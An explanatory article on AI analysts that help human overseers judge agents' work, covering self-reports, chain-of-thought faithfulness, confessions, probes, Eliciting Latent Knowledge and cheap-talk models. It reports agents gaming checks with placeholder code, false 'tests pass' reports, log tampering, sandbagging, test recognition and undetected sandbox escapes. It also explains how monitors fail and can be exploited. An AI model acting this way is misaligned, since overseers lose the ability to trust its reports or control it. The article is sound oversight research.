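# AI analysts for human overseers and dependence on an AI system's self-reports

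## The overseer's problem and the case for AI analysts

An AI analyst is an AI system that helps a person judge the work of another AI system. AI systems now complete work too large or too specialised for the people in charge to inspect, so those people often know the work mainly through the systems' own reports. An analyst can help by reading the evidence for them, looking for faults, or arguing against the system's conclusions. Supporters expect analysts to make people less dependent on these reports, while sceptics expect people to depend on the analyst's reports instead.

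In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in the programming language Rust. The old version had 535,496 lines. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel for eleven days and produced a single proposed change that added more than a million lines. Nobody was going to read all of it. Sumner instead relied on a test suite that existed before the rewrite, additional copies of Claude that reviewed the code, and his own monitoring of the process, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Before he accepted the change, he also checked by hand that the tests were really running and that nothing was skipping them.

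A manager in Sumner's position who commissioned a similar rewrite but could not read Rust might have only a closing message that the work is finished and all tests pass. The message may be true, but possibly only because the system switched off the tests that failed. Partway through the Bun project, Claude was told to get every part of the program to compile and took this as permission to replace the troublesome functions with empty placeholders. If Claude had reported then that everything compiled, the report would have been accurate, but the software would not have worked.

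The manager here is the *overseer*, the person or body that must judge the work and decide what to do about it. The system that did the work is the *agent*. Its closing message is a *self-report*, meaning any account of the agent's work or reasoning whose content the agent determines. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes self-reports from the other records a coding agent leaves behind. The agent writes its plan and its final report, while the surrounding software, not the agent, logs each command as the agent issues it. An overseer who has the report but lacks the log, or cannot follow it, faces an *information asymmetry*, in which the agent knows things about its work that the overseer does not.

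A self-report can mislead without any intent to deceive. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose program could not find its database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported that the tables would now exist in time. The user discovered that this was false only by restarting the server and seeing the same errors, because the new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to carry out. Holloran (2026), in *"Tests Pass" Is a Claim, Not a Fact*, had a similar experience with two agents that made the same change on the same day. Both reported passing tests, but both changes failed within minutes once the project's server ran its automated checks. In both cases someone could check the agent's claim with little effort, which the manager with a million lines of Rust cannot do.

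### From scarce time to scarce ability

The research field that deals with this problem is called *scalable oversight*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced it with the example of a robot that cleans offices. The owner wants the robot to maximise how satisfied they would be after carefully inspecting the office for a few hours. They are able to judge whether the office is clean, but they don't have time to inspect it that carefully for every training example. The robot therefore learns from signals that take less time to check, such as whether the owner looks pleased or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot that learns from visible dirt may learn to hide it. The paper's main suggestion was to combine a small number of careful evaluations with a large number of quick ones, and to have the robot learn when the quick ones can be trusted.

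Paul Christiano, one of the paper's co-authors, identified a difficulty that more time does not cure, and called it the *informed oversight* problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, gives a compact formal version. An agent A produces some output *y*. The overseer B gives it a score B(*y*), which is meant to estimate the output's real value U(*y*). Training pushes A towards outputs with high scores. That is harmless if the score is an *efficient* estimate relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot foresee where the score will be wrong:

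E_A[B(*y*)] = E_A[U(*y*)] for every *y* that A could produce,

where E_A is the expectation given everything A knows. If the equation fails for some output, A has a reason to produce that output and collect a score it does not deserve.

The equation can fail even when the overseer is more intelligent than the agent. In Christiano's example, the overseer wants original work and the agent plagiarizes an obscure source. The copy reads as well as an original would, so B(*y*) is high. U(*y*) is low because the text is copied, but only the agent knows that. The overseer's intelligence does not help if it has never seen the source. Christiano later pointed out that the equation can also fail when the overseer sees everything the agent sees, if the agent understands something in it that the overseer does not. The asymmetry therefore has two components, what the agent has observed and what it can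 understand from its observations, and a remedy for one may not fix the other.

As AI systems improved, researchers worried more about whether overseers could understand the systems' work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed that agents learn what to aim for from users' feedback, so a user who cannot tell good work from bad will teach the agent the wrong goal. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined scalable oversight as the supervision of systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, a definition that hardly fits the earlier example of a busy owner with a cleaning robot. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) likewise uses the term for aligning models smarter than humans.

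In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike argued that AI can do increasingly difficult tasks, but people's unaided ability to evaluate those tasks does not keep pace. Once the tasks are too difficult for people to evaluate reliably on their own, human feedback is no longer a dependable guide. Leike proposed using a second AI to help people evaluate the first one's work, so that they can reliably evaluate harder tasks.

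### What an analyst does

An *analyst* is a separate AI system that helps the overseer judge the agent. The kinds of help it can give differ in how much they leave for the overseer to decide. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) describes the options for an assistant that checks facts for human raters. The assistant could show everything its searches found or only the passages it cites, and it could include or omit a verdict on whether the statement is true. It could also present the reasoning for opposing verdicts. Researchers have developed this idea further as *debate*, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. More guidance saves the rater work but may also mislead the rater.

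Sumner's reviewers were *critics*, analysts that point out faults. One of them found that the new code released a block of memory that another component was still using and would later release again. The critic identified the line and explained the failure, and the repair changed only that line. A programmer can evaluate a criticism like this in minutes, even if finding the fault would have taken days.

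At the far end, the analyst makes the decisions with little human involvement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, assumes that human oversight of very powerful models will be too expensive to apply to every action. It therefore describes delegating most oversight to cheaper AI systems, which score the agent's behaviour during training and monitor it afterwards. The paper acknowledges that these systems will be less accurate than careful oversight and typically weaker than the agents they monitor.

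### The argument for analysts

The proposals differ in detail, but they share an argument with four premises.

1. Access: the analyst can reach evidence that the agent does not control.
2. Competence: the analyst is able enough to interpret that evidence.
3. Separation: the analyst's errors and interests are separate from the agent's.
4. Checkability: the overseer can check what the analyst reports and need not simply defer to it.

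Therefore the overseer depends less on the agent's self-reports, and judges the work better.

Bun's test suite is a good example of access. It predates the rewrite and is written in a language that does not depend on the one Bun itself uses. If the manager's analyst runs the suite on a machine the agent cannot access, the result does not depend on the agent's closing message. Tests that the agent wrote for the rewrite would be much weaker evidence.

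*Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, a post by a co-founder of Transluce, which builds tools for studying AI systems, argues that an analyst needs to be very good at oversight but does not need to exceed the agent in general ability. According to the post, developers can train an analyst for oversight because AI systems produce enormous quantities of transcripts and internal measurements to learn from. The post also gives a reason to expect analysts to be independent of the agent's developer. If good analysts do not require the most advanced general models, organisations that do not build such models could make them, without the conflict of interest of a company that evaluates its own product.

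Sumner used a different kind of separation, giving the reviewing copies of Claude the changed code without the reasoning behind it and telling them to assume the code was wrong. Sumner compares this to the custom that programmers do not review their own work. The arrangement keeps the author's justifications away from the reviewer, but it does not address mistakes that both make because they are the same model.

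Checkability relies on findings being easier to confirm than to discover. The Transluce post gives the example of a coding assistant that inserts malicious code into a user's program. Constructing a situation in which this happens is hard, but recognising it afterwards is easy. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* extends the idea by having the analyst answer with a short program that a person can run. Suppose the overseer asks when a model *sandbags*, or deliberately performs below its ability. The analyst's program gives the model a batch of tasks twice, once labelled as a safety evaluation and once without the label. It scores the replies from 0 to 10 and flags the batch if the average score is more than 1.5 points lower with the label. The overseer can rerun the program to confirm its output, but this doesn't show whether the scores can be trusted, because another AI model does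 the scoring and a third writes the tasks.

### The rival claim

*Oversight Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes analysts as systems that study other models and report to people in terms they can act on. The sceptic objects that the analyst's report is one more account by an AI system, and that the overseer may be no better placed to judge it than the agent's own account. On this view analysts produce only *shifted dependence*: the overseer relies less on the agent's word but correspondingly more on the analyst's, which they cannot check. This objection covers several different complaints, depending on which premise the sceptic rejects.

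Suppose the analyst has no access to the agent's logs. It reads the agent's summary, the comments the agent left in the code and the test results the agent pasted into its message, and reports that all is well. The manager now has two documents that agree, but the analyst's report relies entirely on what the agent provided. The manager still depends on the agent's self-reports, and that dependence is now harder to see, which is arguably worse. This failure is also the easiest to fix, since someone can give the analyst the logs.

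Access to the logs will not help an analyst that lacks the competence to understand them. An analyst that cannot work out what a million lines of code do may rely on the agent's explanation or guess. If it guesses, the manager has replaced an informed source with an uninformed one. This is a real concern because DeepMind expects AI judges to usually be weaker than the agents they oversee. The plagiarism example shows that a stronger analyst would not be safe either.

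There is a mild and a severe objection to separating the analyst from the agent. The mild one is that if both come from the same supplier or learned from similar data, they share blind spots, so the analyst's approval adds little to the agent's own. The severe one applies even if they have different makers. A commenter on the Transluce post argues that the relationship between the two systems is always adversarial, and that an agent growing more capable could learn to deceive even an analyst that is superhuman at grading. If the analyst takes the place of B in Arbital's equation, the agent only needs to predict where the analyst's scores go wrong. Training then selects conduct that exploits the analyst's errors, so those errors are no longer unrelated to the agent's conduct. The commenter considers using analysts only for audits, so that the agent learns less about them, but adds that this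 would give up some of their value.

Someone who rejects checkability can accept that the analyst has the evidence, understands it and has no stake in the outcome, and still argue that the manager cannot tell whether the memory fault it reports is real. A programmer could tell, so checkability depends on the overseer as well as the finding. The manager could engage a second analyst to check the first, but would then have the same problem with the second. Only this version exactly fits the phrase "shifted dependence". Being unable to check the findings also exposes the manager to *over-reliance*, which means following an AI's advice when it is wrong and one would have done better without it.

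### Three outcomes that can come apart

The argument's conclusion has two parts, less dependence and better judgement. "Less dependence" is ambiguous, because an overseer can stop depending on the agent and still depend entirely on AI. An overseer *depends* on a source, in the sense used here, to the extent that their verdict would change if the source reported something else while the facts stayed the same. Dependence can be measured by altering the reports and counting the verdicts that change.

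Suppose an agent delivers 100 pieces of software and reports that they all work, but 20 are faulty. The overseer must accept or reject each one.

| What the overseer does | Correct verdicts | Depends on the agent's report? | Depends on any AI's report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the agent | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Believes an analyst that restates the agent's report | 80 | Yes, through the analyst | Yes |
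| Believes an analyst that examines the software and is right 90 times | 90 | No | Yes |
| Believes an analyst that examines the software and is right 70 times | 70 | No | Yes |
| Runs tests written by people, which pass all working pieces and catch 15 faulty ones | 95 | No | No |
| Rejects everything | 20 | No | No |

With the analyst that is right 90 times, the overseer depends on the analyst instead of the agent and is better off. With the analyst that is right 70 times, the overseer is no longer influenced by the agent but judges worse than someone who simply believed it. Rejecting everything removes all dependence on AI, with ruinous results. Improved accuracy is therefore not evidence that an analyst has reduced dependence on AI, and an overseer who stops listening to the agent has not necessarily learned anything about the work.

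People are mostly right to rely on doctors and accountants whose work they cannot check, and a good record is likewise a reason to rely on an AI analyst. But that record covers only the cases somebody has already scored. The DeepMind document makes a related point that human oversight can be good enough to prevent harm in the average case and still miss a rare failure that does serious damage. An analyst with an excellent record may be wrong about such a case, and whether anyone notices in time will depend on whether the overseer has a way to find out other than asking the analyst.

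## Self-reports and the evidence that can replace them

An analyst can make an overseer less dependent on an agent's self-reports only if the analyst has other evidence to examine. In a software project, an agent usually leaves files and a record of its commands as well as its closing message. It often also leaves a *chain of thought*, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers or acts. Other people can run the finished program and, if they have access to the model, record its *activations*, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. The table ranks this evidence by how much control the agent has over it, from most to least.

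| Evidence | What an analyst can learn from it | When it is still a self-report |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's statements and summaries | What the agent claims, and where to start looking | Always |
| Its written chain of thought | Plans, doubts and shortcuts missing from the summary | Always, though the agent has less freedom over it when it needs the text to do the task |
| Logs it can write to | The order of events, if nobody has edited them | Whenever the agent could have added, changed or deleted entries |
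| Logs it cannot reach | Which commands ran and what came back | When a command only printed words that the agent composed |
| The state of the files or systems it changed | What exists now, whatever the agent says about it | When the analyst relies on the agent's comments, or on files the agent picked out |
| Fresh tests run by others | How the work behaves in conditions the agent did not choose | When the tests only repeat checks that the agent designed |
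| Its internal activations | Information the model holds but has not written down | When the analyst asks the agent what they mean |

The evidence that is hardest for the agent to falsify is often the evidence a manager most needs an analyst to interpret. A manager can read a summary in a minute but can't use a list of activations without help. The entries in each row also depend on details. For example, a secure log may prove that the agent ran a command, even though the command only printed "all tests passed".

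### How much a report changes the verdict

To measure how far overseers depend on a report, researchers could collect finished jobs, write a favourable and an unfavourable report on each, and show overseers one or the other at random. The files stay exactly as they were. Dependence is the difference that the report makes to the chance of approval:

D = P(approve | favourable report) − P(approve | unfavourable report), with the facts held fixed.

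If overseers approve 90% of the jobs when the report is favourable and 10% of the same jobs when it is not, D is 0.80.

An analyst opens a second route from the report to the verdict, because the analyst may read the report too. If the effects simply add together, the total is

D = d + a × m,

where d is the report's direct effect on the overseer, a is the effect of the analyst's verdict on the overseer, and m is the effect of the report on the analyst's verdict.

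The following figures are hypothetical. Without an analyst, a favourable report raises the chance of approval by 0.80. With one, the overseer pays less attention to the report, so its direct effect falls to 0.20, while a favourable verdict from the analyst raises the chance of approval by 0.60. Suppose the analyst works mainly from the report, so that a favourable report raises the chance of a favourable verdict by 0.70. Total dependence on the report is then 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.62. The overseer may feel far less dependent on the report because its direct effect has fallen by three quarters, but its total effect has fallen by less than a quarter.

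Now suppose the analyst inspects the files, and the report still moves its verdict by only 0.10, perhaps by suggesting where to look. The total is then 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.26. If the analyst merely repeats the report, m is 1 and the total returns to 0.80. In all these cases, the overseer's dependence on the analyst's verdict is 0.60. An analyst that showed only evidence might lower that figure as well.

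Real effects rarely add up this simply. For instance, an overseer may trust a favourable report much more once the analyst agrees with it. The experiment would still measure the total effect correctly, but nobody could divide it cleanly between the two routes.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as the report. Suppose the agent wrote both the closing message and the test log, and the researchers swap only the message. An analyst that trusts the log will give the same verdict and appear independent, although the agent could have changed that verdict by writing a different log. The researchers have to swap everything the agent could have written, so they need to know where each piece of evidence belongs in the ranking before they can measure the analyst's dependence on the agent.

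### What a chain of thought leaves out

Experiments on whether a chain of thought is *faithful*, meaning that it shows what actually caused the answer, usually rely on hints. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study of this kind, in which models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the influence of some types of hint as little as 25% of the time.

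*Lie to Me* (2026) found that models acknowledged hints far less often in their final answers than in the reasoning that came before. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, acknowledged them in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and 0.0% of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. An AI analyst reading these models' reasoning would have seen acknowledgments that a person reading only the answers would almost always have missed.

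The exact rates are less reliable than the gap, because they depend on someone's decision about whether a vague phrase counts as an acknowledgement. *Lie to Me* used two automated methods, and one rated 69.7% of the reasoning faithful overall while the other rated 82.6% faithful. They differed most over hints that appeal to the user's opinion or to the model's earlier answers. In every family of models tested, hints that exert social pressure produced less faithful reasoning than hints that invite the model to break a rule.

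Chains of thought can still be useful to an analyst, particularly when a model cannot carry out a complicated plan without notes. Following a hint takes no working out, so the model has no need to write the hint down. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that saw only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors that read its chain of thought, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that a weak monitor gained more from extra thinking time when it could read the stronger agent's reasoning. Asking the agent follow-up questions and passing its reasoning about them to the monitor also helped, although this gives the monitor more text written by the agent itself.

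The two sets of results are compatible if the analyst gives incriminating reasoning more weight than innocent reasoning. An agent that writes "I will skip the failing tests" gives strong evidence against itself, because it had little reason to write this if it was untrue. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence, because the hint experiments show that models often leave out what influenced them. When an analyst reads only the reasoning, its reports of misbehavior are therefore more reliable than its reports that nothing is wrong.

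### Training agents to confess

Some researchers have tried to improve the self-report itself. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI had a model answer a request and then write a *confession* stating whether it had followed its instructions. Training rewarded the confession only for honesty, separately from the answer, so a model that cheated lost no reward by admitting it. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reported that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases.

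The 4.4% figure is a good result for a cheap method, but it could be low either because the model confesses nearly every violation or because it commits few. If the model broke its instructions in 10% of cases, for example, a figure of 4.4% would mean that it concealed or overlooked almost half of its violations.

A confession is also limited to what the agent can recognise. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that overseers can usually find a hidden goal if the model is aware of having it, but that cases where the model lacks that awareness are usually much harder to catch. Rewarding honest confessions during training requires something to judge whether each one is honest. If that judge misses certain faults, the agent may learn to confess only the faults that the judge can find.

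Confessions therefore stay in the top row of the ranking. They can still save an analyst a lot of work, since it can use an admission to decide which files to open first. But the manager of the Rust rewrite would be unwise to accept the software just because the agent confessed nothing.

### Records, files and fresh tests

A log of an agent's actions is better evidence than the agent's own account if the agent cannot edit the log. OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to alter the records of their own runs, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Accounts differ on how well such attempts work. The same article reports that METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence of successful tampering with the agents' reasoning, whereas Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes METR as finding that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from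 a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had been "successfully spoofed in some places". The remedy is ordinary computer security, with separate software writing the log and storing it where the agent has no permission to change it.

Even a perfect log records only the agent's actions. If it shows that the agent deleted a test file, the analyst can't tell from that whether the agent was removing a duplicate or hiding a failure. Taylor's summary of AISI's research describes monitoring actions alone as a floor for oversight. This monitoring works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating, but many harmful actions are not.

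The state of the files, by contrast, is evidence of whether the work is any good. The user whose agent claimed to have created the missing database tables found out the truth by restarting the server, without needing to know what the agent had been thinking. Files are still imperfect evidence because the agent made them. A comment describing what a function does is a self-report, even though it is in the file the analyst is inspecting. Unfinished work can also pass inspection, as Claude's empty placeholders did when they compiled.

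Running the software catches many faults that reading it would miss. But a test, even one as independent of the agent as Bun's old test suite, covers only the conditions that the tester thought of. Tests of an agent's own behaviour are less convincing than tests of a finished product, because an agent that recognises a test can behave better in it than it would elsewhere. In one test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, 凤凰网 reports. The tester therefore cannot assume that the model was unaware of the test, though this does not prove that the model behaved differently because of it.

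### Reading the activations

Activations are attractive as evidence because the agent does not write them for anyone to read. Researchers usually study them with a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether the model is about to follow a hint. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin compared probes with an AI monitor that read the entire chain of thought. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning predicted its use of hints as well as the monitor did, and those applied after the reasoning did better.

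Developers already use activation probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of AI reviewers and investigators.

However, a probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect, and predicting the use of a planted hint is much easier than establishing why an agent restructured a million lines of code. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whom Henry quotes, wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act in complex environments and reason at length. Probes also need training examples for which people already know the right answers, which severely limits their use on an agent whose work people cannot judge.

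### Which evidence may degrade

In May 2026 AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, a forecast by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues of how well these kinds of evidence will last. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities, and reviewed the research literature. They concluded that current oversight depends on properties of today's AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers intervene. The report describes more than twenty ways this could happen and rates how likely each is to happen before AI research is fully automated.

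The chain of thought is currently the most informative of these sources, but there is a significant risk of losing it. Developers might adopt *latent reasoning*, in which a model thinks in its internal state and writes nothing that people can read. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that experts disagreed about whether such designs will take over. Memory could also become harder to read, because current systems store their memories as text but future ones may store them as lists of numbers or keep changing their own weights while in use. Tests of behaviour are also losing value as models learn to recognise them.

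None of the possible replacements for these sources was ready. The report calls activation-reading methods a promising backstop, but still too immature to make up for losses elsewhere. It lists confessions among the training methods that are mostly at an early stage. Many of the experts thought such training methods could become central to oversight with enough effort, but they disagreed about whether honesty learned in training would carry over to real use.

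UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. The primer repeats the warning that some of the most useful techniques could degrade. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested new models before their release and published a research paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, on the same day as the primer. They reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were already weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

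One of these tests, reported by 凤凰网, measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no earlier model tested had got beyond problems of about 6 minutes. This matters because the case for reading chains of thought assumes that models need them for difficult work. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

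In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, an isolated environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% figure excludes the 64% of its runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions. Even so, the rise in undetected escapes is a bad sign for an analyst that can read only a log.

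An early OpenAI study found that models became less able to control the content of their chains of thought as they reasoned for longer and went through additional training. It concluded that this ability was unlikely to pose a major risk at the time. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, can increase this control. It also found that stronger base models could reason better without writing anything down. OpenAI acknowledges that these are imperfect measures of monitorability, but based on both results it expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning, so the earlier study's reassurance should now carry little weight.

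Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes rewarding a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output, measured by *mutual information*, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The method needs no human labels and no monitor. The researchers tried it on three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because the model had learned to evade a monitor, and it helped all three. Reasoning that predicts an output well may still omit what caused it, so the method does not solve the problem that the hint experiments revealed.

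Any training that affects the chain of thought risks making it less reliable as evidence. A developer who rewards reasoning for looking harmless may get harmless-looking reasoning whatever the model does. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep the most informative and fragile evidence out of training, so that it can serve as an independent check. But this could rule out some forms of training that reward good reasoning steps and might make models safer. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) acknowledges that such training may turn out to be the right choice even if it makes the reasoning less useful to monitors.

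### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

If the chain of thought does become useless, an overseer's recordings of every activation might not be enough, even though they would give an analyst access to everything the agent knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to explain why.

Suppose an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. One of its parts, the *predictor*, takes a proposed series of actions and predicts what the vault's cameras will show afterwards. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Under one plan, a thief takes the diamond and places a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the theft somewhere in its activations. But the video shows a diamond, so a person who watches it will approve the plan.

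The owners therefore train a *reporter*, a further network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions in plain language. They collect cases, label each one according to whether the diamond is still there, and reward the reporter for matching the labels. Let *z* stand for the predictor's activations. Training could produce either of two reporters:

- A direct translator: T(*z*) = what the predictor's own information implies about the diamond.
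- A human simulator: H(*z*) = what a person would believe about the diamond after watching the predicted video.

Whenever people label a case correctly, T(*z*) = H(*z*), so the two reporters earn the same reward and the owners cannot tell which one they have. The reporters give different answers only when the video would fool people, which is when the owners need the truth. If the video does fool people and they record that the diamond is safe, training penalises the translator and rewards the simulator.

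The reporter is an analyst with perfect access to the predictor, but it may still tell overseers only what they would have believed without it. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" looks for a training method that would rule this out, and for each proposal it tries to describe a possible world in which the method would fail. One proposal gives AI assistance to the people who label the cases, so that they can label harder ones correctly, but the reporter could learn to simulate a person with that assistance. Another favours simple reporters, because a simulator needs a complicated model of human thought. This works if translating the predictor's concepts into human ones is simpler than simulating a person, but translation could be more complicated if the two sets of concepts are very different. The paper finds no method that survives every such case.

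One reply is that a method can be useful without working in every conceivable world. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) searches a model's activations, without human labels, for a pattern that behaves as truth should, giving a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) objects that many patterns unrelated to truth pass the same test, and that the method may pick out whatever is most prominent, such as the opinion of a character in the text.

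Mallen and colleagues got more encouraging results in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, then used probes to look for the correct answers in the activations. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train the probe. This is direct evidence that a probe can find the correct answer in a model's activations when the model's output is wrong. But the researchers had trained the errors in themselves and knew the right answers. A model that makes errors on cue is also much easier to study than one whose concepts people do not share.

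Christiano later suggested giving up translation and looking for anomalies instead. Ordinarily, the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because there is a diamond in the vault. If it predicts the same image for an unfamiliar internal reason, the system can raise an alarm even if no one knows what that reason is. The obvious drawback is false alarms, since an agent will often do something new but harmless.

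The owners could also send someone to open the vault. If they do this for a random sample of cases, including some where the video looks perfect, the labels for those cases will be correct even when the video is misleading, and a reporter that simulates a person watching the video will lose reward. This is the strongest practical reply as long as people have some way to establish the facts. It does not help with the cases that worried the authors most, in which the agent could deceive the inspector as well as the camera, or the inspector would not understand what was in the vault.

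## What economic models say about a second adviser

An overseer who cannot inspect something directly has to rely on someone else's report of it. Economists have studied this position since the early 1980s, usually with human experts in mind. In their models, a *principal* makes a decision after hearing from an adviser who knows more but would prefer a slightly different decision. Here the overseer is the principal, the agent is the adviser, and an analyst is a second adviser. The models give fairly exact conditions for when a second adviser is worth having.

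### One biased adviser

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. An adviser sends a message that the principal cannot verify, and sending it does not itself affect the adviser's payoff. Economists call such messages *cheap talk*. An AI agent's announcement that all tests pass is cheap talk to a manager who can neither read the code nor run the tests.

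Suppose the manager must decide what share of next month's budget to spend on repairing the rewritten software. The share needed, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent knows it. If the manager spends a share *a*, the manager's loss is (*a* − θ)². The agent wants the manager to spend 5% of the budget more than is needed, so its loss is (*a* − θ − *b*)², where the bias *b* is 1/20.

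The agent cannot credibly report the exact figure. If the manager believed exact figures, the agent would add 0.05 to each one. A manager who expected this would subtract 0.05, the agent would add more, and the figures would soon be uninformative. A vaguer report can be credible because the agent wants only slightly more money, and claiming a much higher range would get it too much. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the adviser in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in.

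A manager who knows only the interval spends its midpoint. An agent whose figure lies exactly on a boundary must therefore be equally content with the midpoints on either side. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, reduces this condition to a rule for the boundaries:

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4*b*

Each interval is wider than the one below it by 4*b*, which here is 1/5. If the lowest has width *t*, three intervals fill the range when *t* + (*t* + 1/5) + (*t* + 2/5) = 1, so *t* = 2/15 and the boundaries are at 2/15 and 7/15. Four intervals would need a negative width, *t* = −1/20, so the agent can credibly distinguish at most three. It can say "low", "middle" or "high", and the manager will spend about 7%, 30% or 73% of the budget. The top interval covers more than half the range because the manager has most reason to doubt a claim of great need.

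| How the manager decides | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Ignores the agent and spends half the budget | 0.0833 |
| Hears "low", "middle" or "high" and spends the midpoint | 0.0159 |
| Lets the agent choose any share | 0.0024 |
| Lets the agent choose, up to 95% of the budget | 0.0023 |

The second row is the variance that remains after the agent's message, about a fifth of what it was with no advice. The last two rows are awkward for anyone who wants overseers to depend less on agents. An agent that is free to choose overspends by 0.05 almost every time, which causes the manager very little loss. A manager who insists on deciding loses more, because the agent's message is vague. This holds only because the bias is small. Letting an agent choose freely when it wants an extra half of the budget would cause twice the loss of ignoring it, and a manager may be unable to tell which kind of agent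 this one is.

The agent's credibility also shrinks quickly as its bias grows. With a bias of 1/100 it could distinguish seven intervals, and with a bias of 1/4 or more it could convey nothing. Coarser questions can help. If the software could need only 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the budget, an agent with a bias of 5% would tell the truth, because the next figure up would be further from what it wants than the true one.

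Longer conversations help only a little. Wolitzky describes a scheme for a bias of 1/10 in which the agent first reveals whether the need exceeds 20%. With probability 5/9, a lottery then allows it to reveal whether the need also exceeds 40%. The risk of losing that second chance makes the agent more candid at the start, but the manager's average loss falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports laboratory experiments in which people were more honest than the model predicts. Advisers revealed more and their listeners relied on them more than predicted, although average payoffs were close to the prediction. Overseers would be unwise to count on the same honesty from an AI system that has learned to win approval.

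### Two advisers on one question

If the manager now brings in an analyst that inspects the software, the agent may reveal less. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, gave the principal an imperfect but unbiased signal of the truth and found that this can make the adviser's message less informative. An adviser loses less by being vague when it expects the principal to correct the worst mistakes. The manager may still gain overall, but less than the quality of the inspection would suggest.

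If the analyst knows exactly what the agent knows, the manager could in theory get the whole truth by asking both at once and threatening to take an action that is bad for both if their answers differ. Each tells the truth because it expects the other to. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders" and doubts that it is robust. The doubt is justified because an honest mistake by either adviser would trigger the punishment, and a manager who has just heard two conflicting reports may not want to carry it out.

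In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a principal who consults two experts in turn, the second after hearing the first. If both experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting only the less biased one. For example, an expert who also wants a bigger budget has little reason to expose the other's inflated request. If their biases are opposed, consulting both always helps, and a further round in which the experts can rebut each other may bring out the full truth. Proponents of debate between AI systems hope for a similar effect.

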